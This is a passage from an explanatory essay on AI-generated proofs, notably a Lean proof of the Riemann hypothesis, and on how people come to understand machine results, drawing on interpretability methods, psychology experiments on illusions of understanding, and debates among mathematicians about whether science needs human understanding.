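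Holtz's gap and Rubinstein's gap are in the same region as the difficulty on Naskręcki's map. The analysis, which turns the upper limit into a statement about zeros, became readable within days. It resembles arguments number theorists have used for a century. The new idea seems to be in the arithmetic that supplies the limit, and that arithmetic has taken much longer to explain.

### Shorter and clearer

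Sernau's group posted two editions of the new proof, and the longer one, at about 300,000 lines, is meant for reading. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, thinks that proofs are similar. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests that one obvious measure of a proof's comprehensibility is its size relative to a shared library of known definitions and theorems. The two editions are a useful test of this common idea.

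A proof that repeats the same 50-line argument 200 times with small changes takes 10,000 lines. Stating the argument once as a general lemma and citing it 200 times, in one line each, takes 250. The short version also shows that the 200 cases are alike, which a reader of the long version might never notice. Letovsky points out that an AI can make a proof longer and harder to understand by failing to introduce definitions that would remove such repetition. In his view, a machine's proof that gives no insight may have a clearer equivalent, and the task is to search for it.

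This seems right about much of what people do when they digest a proof, but length can't be the only measure. A programmer can shorten a program by using one-letter names and putting several steps on each line, but nobody would find it clearer. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria. The two editions suggest that removing unnecessary mathematics helps the reader, but removing signposts hurts.

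### Explanations written by AI

AI did much of the explaining as well as the proving. Claude helped with Sernau's rewriting, three systems helped to write Rubinstein's guide, and Fukui mentions that AI agents had read the whole compact edition, though no human had yet refereed their reading. This is partly why the explanations came so fast. It also creates a problem, because Lean can check the proof but not whether the prose describes the code correctly.

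*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of all 175,187 files, is unusually open about the limits of its labels. A program sorted the files by field of mathematics, using the definitions each file mentions, and a language model also read files and judged their field. The two agreed about half the time. In the other cases, either at least one was wrong or the file belongs to more than one field, so the map's author advises readers to treat the labels as a guide. A polished paragraph written by AI may carry no such warning. The best defence is probably to link each explanation to the lines it is about, as Naskręcki did, so that a doubtful reader can check them.

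### Results that people digested quickly

In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof also had a certificate from the proof assistant Lean.

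The conjecture is about how much of its input a computer has to read. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and looks at the string only once. Its chance of answering yes is then a formula in the bits in which no product has more than two of them, such as

1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂x₃/4

If a quantum computer reads the string ten times, the products in the formula for its chance of answering yes can have up to 20 bits. The conjecture is that if this chance varies noticeably from string to string, at least one bit has a noticeable effect on it. In the example, that bit is x₁, which changes the chance by 1/2. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, put its value into the formula, and repeat this with the remaining bits. After a moderate number of reads, the chance hardly varies, and the computer can use the remaining formula to answer.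 So if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't solve a problem on most strings with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out this use of their conjecture long before anyone could prove it. Only a one-sentence statement about polynomials remained to be proved, and specialists already knew what would follow from it. That probably made the proof easier to understand. The conclusion of the Riemann proof is just as short, but the proof draws on several large fields that few people have mastered together.

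Experts also worked through some other machine proofs in number theory quickly. In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and states that every zero lies at least some fixed distance to the left of a = 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

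Youness Lamzouri replaced a machine's proof with one that was easier to understand. In the summer a research version of Claude proved that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line and are "simple", meaning that the function is zero only once there, as x − 1 is at 1 but (x − 1)² is not. Its proof used large matrices, and Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, says that its main mechanism was not immediately transparent. He replaced the matrices with a single inequality. His proof then relies mainly on a known theorem of Hugh Montgomery's about the spacing between zeros, in a later form that doesn't assume the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists had used that theorem for decades, so they could see why the result holds in terms they already understood.

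Andrew Granville also reworked OpenAI's proof that there are no Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. His *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) gives a more precise and "arguably easier" proof. He drew on reworkings by other mathematicians, and Claude helped with technical details. The general form of the Riemann proof rules out Siegel zeros too, so Granville's result is no longer needed to show that there are none. But his argument is far shorter, and someone who wants to know why there are none can read it.

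### Finding which inputs a model relies on

People can at least follow a proof one step at a time, but an opaque model gives only outputs, so they have to find another way to explain its results. One method is to identify which inputs most affect the outputs, and in 2021 this led to a new theorem about knots.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. For most knots, the space around the string has a natural geometry in which mathematicians can measure lengths and volumes. They also study knots through algebra, which gives, among other things, a whole number called the signature. Nobody knew of a strong link between the signature and the geometry. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the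 time, compared with about 25 per cent for always guessing the most common value. So there was a link, but the network didn't show what it was.

They then calculated how much a tiny change in each measurement would change the network's answer. If raising one measurement by 0.01 moves the answer by 0.2, and raising another by the same amount moves it by 0.001, the first matters far more. When they averaged these effects over many knots, three measurements stood out, and a network trained on those three alone did about as well as the original.

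All three describe the geometry close to the string, which repeats like wallpaper made of identical parallelograms. One side of each parallelogram represents a trip once round the string, and the other a trip once along it. The mathematicians in the group, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, combined the three measurements into a single number, the slope, which measures how far the parallelogram leans. If the first side is 2 units long and the second side ends 16.6 units further along in the first side's direction, the slope is 16.6/2 = 8.3. The signature is usually close to half the slope, so here it would probably be 4.

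The group first guessed that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never be much larger than the volume of the space around the knot. This was wrong, and they found knots that broke the rule. They then proved a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a fixed number and r roughly measures the length of the shortest loops in the space. The gap can be large only if the volume is large or some loops are very short. The proof doesn't use the network, so readers can follow it without knowing that one was involved.

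The same method revealed much less about the network that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, because its inputs are only pixels. In the knot study, each input was a quantity that mathematicians already had a name and a theory for, so they understood the three that the method picked out. But they still needed their own idea, the slope, to see how the three fitted together.

### Searching for a short formula

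Another method, symbolic regression, looks for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs as the model. A program builds formulas from variables, numbers and operations such as +, × and √, keeps those that fit best, alters them and tests the new versions. It also favours short formulas.

Suppose an opaque model takes a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and predicts how many years the planet takes to go round. For distances of 1, 4, 9 and 16 it gives 1.0, 8.1, 26.9 and 64.1. The program might come back with these candidates, where r is the distance:

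| Formula | Largest difference from the model | Years at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2r − 7 | 3.9 | 413 |
| r × √r | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| a cubic with four fitted numbers | 0 | −683 |

The straight line is too crude. The cubic reproduces the model's predictions exactly, including their errors, but it predicts a negative orbital period for a planet at distance 100. The formula r × √r, where r is the planet's distance, has no fitted numbers and is off by only 0.1. It is Kepler's law for the planets' periods. When a much simpler formula is only slightly less accurate, the program has often found something real. People still needed Newton's work to explain why planets obey the rule, but they can read the rule, test it outside the model's range and try to derive it from something else.

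The result can be no better than the model. When Vafa and colleagues ran a search on their orbit-forecasting network, it gave nonsense because the network had not learned the force. A search of this kind can therefore also reveal that a model contains no simple rule.

A 2025 experiment on dusty plasma, a gas of charged particles with tiny solid grains floating in it, had more success. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, filmed the grains moving in three dimensions and trained neural networks to predict their motion. They built known physics into the model, for example by using separate networks for the forces between grains and the drag of the gas. The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the forces. The researchers then fitted a short formula to the force that the networks had learned.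 The fit showed that the distance over which the force fades depends on the size of the grain, contrary to the theory physicists had been using. This was an easier task than full symbolic regression because the researchers chose the form of the formula themselves.

### Results that may have no short explanation

All these methods assume that a short explanation exists. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram argues that often it doesn't. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to know what it will do is to go through all its steps, or do an equal amount of work some other way. One of his favourite examples, rule 30, starts with a single 1 in a row of 0s and makes each new row from the last. A new cell looks at the three cells above it. If either the middle or the right one is 1, it takes the opposite of the left one, and otherwise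 it copies the left one. The first five rows are

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks random. Nobody knows a shortcut for calculating its millionth entry. The rule is fully known and fits in two sentences, so the difficulty doesn't come from hidden causes. If there is no shortcut, the best answer to "why is that cell a 1?" is the whole calculation.

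Yet part of the same picture is easy to explain. Every row after the first starts with two 1s. The leftmost cell has 0, 0 and 1 above it, and the next has 0, 1 and either 0 or 1. The rule gives 1 in each case. Wolfram says that every irreducible process has infinitely many of these "pockets of reducibility", and that science mostly works inside them. He thinks AI may help find new pockets but can't remove the irreducible part. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million runs of a similar system. It predicted the simple parts well but got the complicated parts only vaguely right.

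Logic gives a more rigorous reason to expect that some theorems have no short proofs. Suppose every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols. A program could then settle whether any statement is a theorem by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, so some theorems have only longer proofs. The same argument works for any other limit that a program can calculate. But it doesn't identify any theorem that people care about, and mathematicians tend to choose questions that connect with ideas they already have. Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature rests on a general principle that he proposed but nobody has proved.

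Past failures to find a short proof are also weak evidence that none exists. After fifty years, the known proofs of the four-colour theorem still rely on long lists of cases, either because no better proof exists or because nobody has had the right idea. The Riemann proof shrank to 1/150 of its original length in five days, so its original length showed little about how long it had to be, and its current length may not show much either.

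A machine result might also have a short explanation that uses concepts people don't have. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions that match no human concept. They note that researchers could locate such a distinction inside a model, switch it on and off and measure its effects, and still be unable to say what it means. They argue formally that finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the possible ways of dividing up a continuous space of internal states are too many to number, so most of them have no description. This proves little, because it is also true of a thermometer's readings, and nobody thinks a thermometer has alien concepts. The important question is which distinctions trained models use, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that it has to be settled by experiment.

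Much of the evidence so far suggests that the concepts inside language models overlap with human ones. Researchers have found patterns inside these models for truth, sentiment and refusal, and a circular arrangement for the days of the week. Some have also argued that models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways, though a later analysis found good evidence of similarity only in which things each model represents as close neighbours. But most of these studies looked for a particular human concept, so they would have missed anything else. Agreement between models doesn't establish an overlap with human concepts either, because two models could share a concept that people lack.

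People can also learn new concepts. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, and English speakers can learn to use both. There may be concepts that nobody has today only because nobody has been taught them, and some researchers have begun to test this by trying to teach people what a machine has learned.

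## Testing whether anyone understands

Anyone who tries to teach people what a machine has learned needs a way to tell whether the lesson worked. Asking them whether they understand isn't enough, because people often feel they understand things they cannot explain.

### Ratings before and after explaining

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, at Yale, published the best-known experiments on this. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure:

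1. People learned a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work.
4. For each of the four, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

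The ratings fell, in two of the studies by about half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that puts the average later rating below about 69 per cent of the first ones. Warning participants that they would have to explain the devices made the drop smaller but did not remove it. Rozenblit and Keil's groups were small, but other teams have since found the same effect in experts, novices and children.

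Most people know that the slider on a zip joins the two rows of teeth, and this can feel like knowing how a zip works. Explaining why the teeth stay joined is harder. Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the slider bends the rows just enough for the bumps to slip into the hollows. Once the rows are straight again, the bumps cannot get out. Someone who knows this can answer a new question, such as why a closed zip may burst if it is bent sharply.

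Ratings fell less for film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the drop is not just a general loss of confidence after a hard task. But some of it may come from the wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use it?" A person who rates her understanding of a can opener highly may be correctly answering the second question. The examples in step 1 should have reduced this confusion, though perhaps not completely. Both ratings are also opinions, and only the question in step 4 tests understanding directly.

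Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics. People also seem to feel more confident in their own understanding when they know that experts understand something. In an experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their own understanding of a scientific finding at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists did not.

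### Newton's dice

Scientists can make a similar mistake about their own calculations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton correctly calculated that rolling at least one six with 6 dice is more likely than rolling at least two with 12 or at least three with 18. The chances are about 66.5, 61.9 and 59.7 per cent respectively.

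Newton also gave a reason in words. The player with 6 dice wins whenever he throws a six, while the player with 12 dice gets nothing for a single six. This argument doesn't depend on how likely a six is, so it should work equally well for loaded dice. If the dice are loaded so that a six comes up one time in four, however, the first player wins 82.2 per cent of the time and the second 84.2 per cent, which reverses the order. Redoing Newton's calculation with the new chance would have shown this, but his explanation would have given the wrong answer.

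Shiffrin and colleagues think that such illusions are common in science, and that a model that predicts well makes them worse because its precision feels like insight. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional need not be under an illusion. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before they see the data. His recommendation seems right, and the dice example shows how it would help. Newton's reason was incomplete, but the main problem was that nobody had used it to predict a case other than the one it was devised to explain.

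### What AI tools might do to scientists

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI will make such illusions more common. They describe four jobs scientists hope to give it: summarising the literature and suggesting hypotheses, replacing human subjects or other data, analysing large datasets, and judging papers. In each, scientists may trust AI because it seems objective and tireless, and then mistake its abilities for their own understanding. For example, a scientist whose model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy may believe she knows why it happens.

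They also worry about whole fields. If AI makes some questions easy to study, scientists may come to think there are no others, and may forget that the tools reflect the choices and data of the people who built them. Messeri and Crockett don't say scientists should avoid AI. They think the risk is low when, for example, a researcher uses it to write code she could have written herself.

Their article is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. In these studies, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who had answered test questions with AI help. Few of the studies involved scientists, so the claim about science is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

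*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a later and better test, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the first group scored 48 per cent higher than the students without AI, and the second group 127 per cent higher. In an exam that all of them then took without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints did about as well. Yet the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

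The practice scores partly measured copying, since students could ask the chatbot for the answer. The exam measured what they could do alone, which is closer to understanding, but a student can pass an exam on familiar kinds of problems by remembering a method.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people for *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. In a typical experiment, people learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Even when both groups had seen the same core facts, those who had read summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, and other people were less willing to follow it. Melumad and Yun suggest that people learn more when they have to find and combine the information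 themselves.

These experiments only partly support Messeri and Crockett. The people who used summaries learned less, but they said their knowledge was shallower, so they were not under much of an illusion. The experiments also measured the quality of the advice, which reflects performance rather than understanding. To test understanding, one could ask the gardeners what they would do differently in heavy clay soil.

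### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether it had learned anything about chess that people did not know, and whether people could learn it.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of internal numbers. The team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers. If there were only two numbers, and one kind of plan always raised the first and lowered the second, the direction "up on the first, down on the second" would mark that kind of plan. They searched for directions that used as few of the numbers as possible. They kept those that held information missing from AlphaZero's numbers for human games, and that a second program without the concept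 could learn from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that showed each concept clearly.

Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, with the continuations it had calculated, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

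| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. They could not simply have copied the answers, because the second set used new positions whose answers they had not been shown. But the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle, and no comparison group of grandmasters solved both sets without a lesson. The second set may therefore have been slightly easier, or the players may have got used to the kind of move the puzzles required. The scoring could also be too strict, since the grandmasters' comments often mentioned AlphaZero's move on a new puzzle before they chose another one.

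Their comments give better evidence of understanding than the scores do. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where it attacked a knight and tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the good one. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which in one line of play allowed White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn spoiled Black's best reply and gave White something to attack. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four puzzles for that concept, and found two of four afterwards.

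That is an explanation, but the grandmaster gave it after seeing the answer. A stronger test would have been to change the position, for instance by moving Black's king to the other side, and ask whether the bishop's detour was still worth making, since a player who understood the idea should be able to answer that.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Strong programs became available to players over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used these events to study how people learn from machines outside the laboratory. They collected more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game.

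Researchers scored each move by professional Go players with KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. If KataGo's choice would win 52 per cent of the time and the player's move would win 49 per cent, the player's move lost 3 points and scored 97. The professionals' scores hardly rose for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs were available, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Once they were available, the gap was about 0.1 points.

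The obvious objection is that players had simply memorised what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved too.
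- Players also improved when they had to answer an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves that a program had played against itself to the record, as if they dated from before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked more original than before.

These tests make it very unlikely that players had only memorised whole sequences. Players could still have learned what a program does with a certain arrangement of stones in a corner and copied it whenever that arrangement appeared, which would work even on a board that nobody had seen before. The study also has no comparison group, since every professional could use the programs, although the timing of the change makes another cause unlikely.

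Shin and colleagues measured the players' performance and showed that copying exact moves cannot explain all of it, but nobody asked the players for their reasons. Chess seems to be in a similar position. Carter writes in *The Legibility Problem* that grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study the moves of chess programs, although those moves are often "too far past the human frontier" for them to understand fully.

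### Testing the machine

The same question applies to the machine. Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them understand something, and described three roles a computer can play.

A computer can act as a microscope, showing people what no experiment can yet show. Simulations of the coronavirus, for example, revealed that the sugars on its spike protein do more than biologists had thought. A computer can also be a source of inspiration. A search for stable forms of ammonia under high pressure turned up an unexpected crystal in which layers of NH₂ alternate with layers of NH₄. Chemists recognised this as a familiar kind of acid-base reaction, and could then expect it in other substances without a simulation. In both roles, people do the understanding. In the third role, the computer is an "agent of understanding" that understands for itself, but Krenn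 and colleagues had found no example of this in 2022.

They gave two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has scientific understanding. The first adapts de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility: the machine can see what follows from a theory without doing an exact calculation, and can use this in a new context. The second is that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They turned the second condition into a test with three participants. A teacher, who may be a human or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart over a range of situations, the teacher has scientific understanding.

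Including a student makes this a better test than a conversation with the machine alone. A fluent machine might impress a referee with phrases picked up from textbooks, but the student has to answer new questions without the machine's help. A good textbook could also teach the student, but it could not answer the referee's questions.

The first condition is hard to apply to a computer, because everything a computer does is calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say this is why they based their test on teaching. They also say the test cannot be used on a large scale, presumably because it needs human students and referees every time.

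Automatic benchmarks are much cheaper, but a model can do well on them without understanding the material. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognise or produce examples of them. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Asking for a definition is a reasonable way to test people, because someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always use one, but it was a poor test of these models. Newer models are far stronger and may well pass, but benchmarks still have to test whether they can use concepts as well as define them. Vafa and colleagues did this with their planetary network by checking whether it could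 apply Newton's law to a task it had not been trained on.

### What a pass would show

A machine that passed the test of Krenn and colleagues would have produced explanations that a person could use in new situations. That would meet most of the working definition of understanding, so it would be strange to insist that the machine had none, though some conclusions would still not follow from its passing.

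Passing the test would not show that the explanation is true. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave this aside, because philosophers have argued that false theories can also give understanding. A machine that taught the theory of phlogiston well could pass. Passing also would not show that the machine found its result in the way it described. Newton's explanation of the dice was not how he got the answer, and the same could be true of a machine's explanation.

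Whether a referee can tell the explanations apart also depends on how many the referee compares. Suppose a referee compares 20 pairs of explanations and has to say which came from the teacher. The usual standard for ruling out luck is about 15 correct answers. A referee who can hear a difference, and is right 60 per cent of the time, would reach 15 only about one time in eight. A short test would therefore pass many teachers whose students understood noticeably less than the teachers did.

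Failing the test would show even less than passing it. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to a person, even if it goes far beyond what experts know. This seems too optimistic, since a mathematician who can't explain her work to a child may still understand it.

*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the possibility that a machine may help people understand something without understanding it itself. Melvin, the program whose random designs led Krenn to a new method, is a good example. He and his colleagues later wrote Theseus, which draws an experiment as a simplified graph. Krenn and Champion recall that one of its solutions, for the simplest kind of quantum system, made the underlying idea clear at once, and that the team could then extend it to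 more complicated systems. This is good evidence that the physicists understood the idea, whether or not Theseus did.

They were less successful with the gravitational-wave detectors. They made sense of one design, but Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis they still had not understood the main idea behind the designs. They would like an AI teacher that draws diagrams, answers questions and sets exercises to check what its students have learned.

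Such exercises could also make the test less dependent on a referee's opinion. If an AI teacher explained the central arithmetic of the Riemann proof to a number theorist, she could try to prove a related theorem without its help. Lean could check her proof, so nobody would have to judge how good the explanation sounded.

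## Whether science needs human understanding

Even if neither the number theorist nor anyone else could prove the related theorem, the Riemann hypothesis would still be proved. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in estimating the number of primes, which depended on the hypothesis, would still hold. Mathematicians could use both results for centuries without knowing why the hypothesis is true. People disagree about how much science would lose without that understanding, largely because they disagree about what science is for.

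### Understanding as the aim

The best-known defence of understanding in mathematics is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which argues that people should ask how mathematicians advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. Thurston gave the example of beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the printout. He also thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. That seems only partly right, since some mathematicians did doubt the proof.

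Thurston's evidence includes an episode from his own career. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others not to enter it, saying he was "cleaning it out". He did not think the interesting questions had run out. He blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and a system that rewards mathematicians for new theorems, because he seemed to be leaving them none to prove. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he tried to teach his way of thinking and sent notes to about 1,200 people.

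This is one man's recollection, and it only partly supports his view. Rapid, correct results can apparently drive people out of a field. But those who left because they saw nothing more to prove might have done so even if they had understood all of his theorems.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding would be worth having even if machines could answer every question, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. For example, a navy official in 1860 could have asked a perfect oracle whether limes are more acidic than lemons and been correctly told yes. He would have had to know something about scurvy to see that this was the wrong question.

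He could, however, have asked what would keep his sailors healthy. A machine that can hold a conversation might also have told him that acidity was irrelevant. So Cohn's argument is weaker when people have a clear goal and the machine does more than answer the question. It is stronger in research, where much of the work is deciding what to ask next, and someone who doesn't understand the last answer will struggle to judge a machine's suggestions.

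Cohn also thinks an impenetrable solution is barely progress. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about prime factors. Even if it is valid, he says, it has had little impact because other mathematicians could not fully understand it. The comparison is a little unfair to machine proofs. Mathematicians have not agreed that Mochizuki's proof is right, so they can't safely use the conjecture either, whereas they can use the Riemann hypothesis.

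In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two meanings of "proof". In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, it is an argument whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. They hold that a genuine proof is both. Until recently, an argument was rarely a proof in one sense without being a proof in the other. They accept that Lean makes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result certain, but call it an answer and not a solution.

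They apply the same standard to number theory in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. One of their reasons is that a proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without trusting anyone else, because in principle she can check the proof herself.

Whether the Riemann code counts as a proof is partly a question of vocabulary, and it seems more useful to ask which purposes of a proof it serves. It establishes the theorem, and it turned every result of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…" into an ordinary theorem without anyone having to understand the code. On the day of its release, it did not give other mathematicians a method they could use elsewhere. That is a serious lack, but it does not justify calling the code "empty".

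Thurston does not speak for all mathematicians, either. According to *As Thurston Says*, educators and philosophers have cited his essay hundreds of times, but equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers describe their practice very differently. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted the essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from the role of proof in the written record. They suggested that his analysis might suit other sciences better, because those sciences have much weaker tools for establishing what is reliable.

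### When a reliable answer is enough

Thomas Hales thinks mathematics matters for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His own work shows why someone might think so. In 1998 he announced a proof, partly by computer, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid of oranges. After several years, the referees had read the argument and could follow its plan, but they reported being 99 per cent certain that it was correct. The formal proof removed the remaining doubt.

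Engineers often need only reliability. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the flaw. An engineer who proves that the next chip divides correctly has little reason to care whether the proof also gives insight.

The mathematician Michael Harris once told Hales that he might forbid anyone to formalise his papers. Hales called this irresponsible and suggested that such an example could eventually lead to collapsing bridges and crashing aeroplanes. Harris recounts the exchange in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* and thinks such disasters extremely unlikely. He is probably right about bridges, since engineers mostly use old, well-tested mathematics. The case for formal checking is much stronger for chips and software.

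Instrumentalism treats scientific theories as tools for prediction, not as descriptions of a hidden reality. In 1543 Andreas Osiander added an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book on the heavens, explaining that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable if the calculations agree with observation. An instrumentalist can likewise welcome an opaque model if its predictions are accurate. Shalyt and colleagues write that programs trained on past weather often forecast better than programs that solve the equations of physics. They also note that ancient writers on optics described the bending of light quite successfully despite wrong ideas about how people see.

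Shalyt and colleagues still want explicit theories. They cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who argued that a theory that only connects inputs with outputs lacks "conceptual handles" for questioning it or proving it wrong.

Mercury's orbit is a good example of what people would lose if they had predictions without understanding. The elliptical orbit turns relative to the stars by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Under Newton's law, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Astronomers therefore knew that 43 were unexplained, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for them. A neural network trained on Mercury's positions would have learned the whole 575 and forecast the planet's position better than Newton's law did, but its users would not have seen that anything needed explaining.

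Instrumentalism works well for purposes like predicting where Mercury will be next year. It works less well when people want to know where a tool will fail, or to find something the tool was not built to predict. Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, adds that theories people can understand let them generate new hypotheses by analogy and connect findings in different fields.

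### Whether explanations slow discovery

The argument for speed is easiest to see in medicine. Suppose a machine finds a drug, trials show that it saves 1,000 lives a year, and working out how it acts would take five years. Waiting for the explanation would mean 5,000 avoidable deaths. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni argue that human understanding is an indispensable aim of science, but even they would let doctors use the drug at once while researchers looked for the explanation. They admit that money and time spent explaining a drug that works cannot go into finding another.

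In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász, one of the mathematicians behind the knot theorem that a neural network suggested, argues against banning AI from some open problems or from mathematics altogether. He compares people who want such bans to cancer researchers who turn down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the process of finding it themselves. He argues that excluding AI works against the public good unless the problems have no value for the public, in which case it is hard to say why the public should pay for the research.

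A third possibility is that a problem is valuable because of what people learn while trying to solve it. Hardly anyone needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but attempts to prove it helped create modern number theory. Juhász can reply that people also learn from a machine's proof, and that most solved problems lead to deeper ones. But this reply assumes, as Juhász does, that people can read the proof. His argument against a ban on AI is convincing, but it applies much less to 17 million lines of code.

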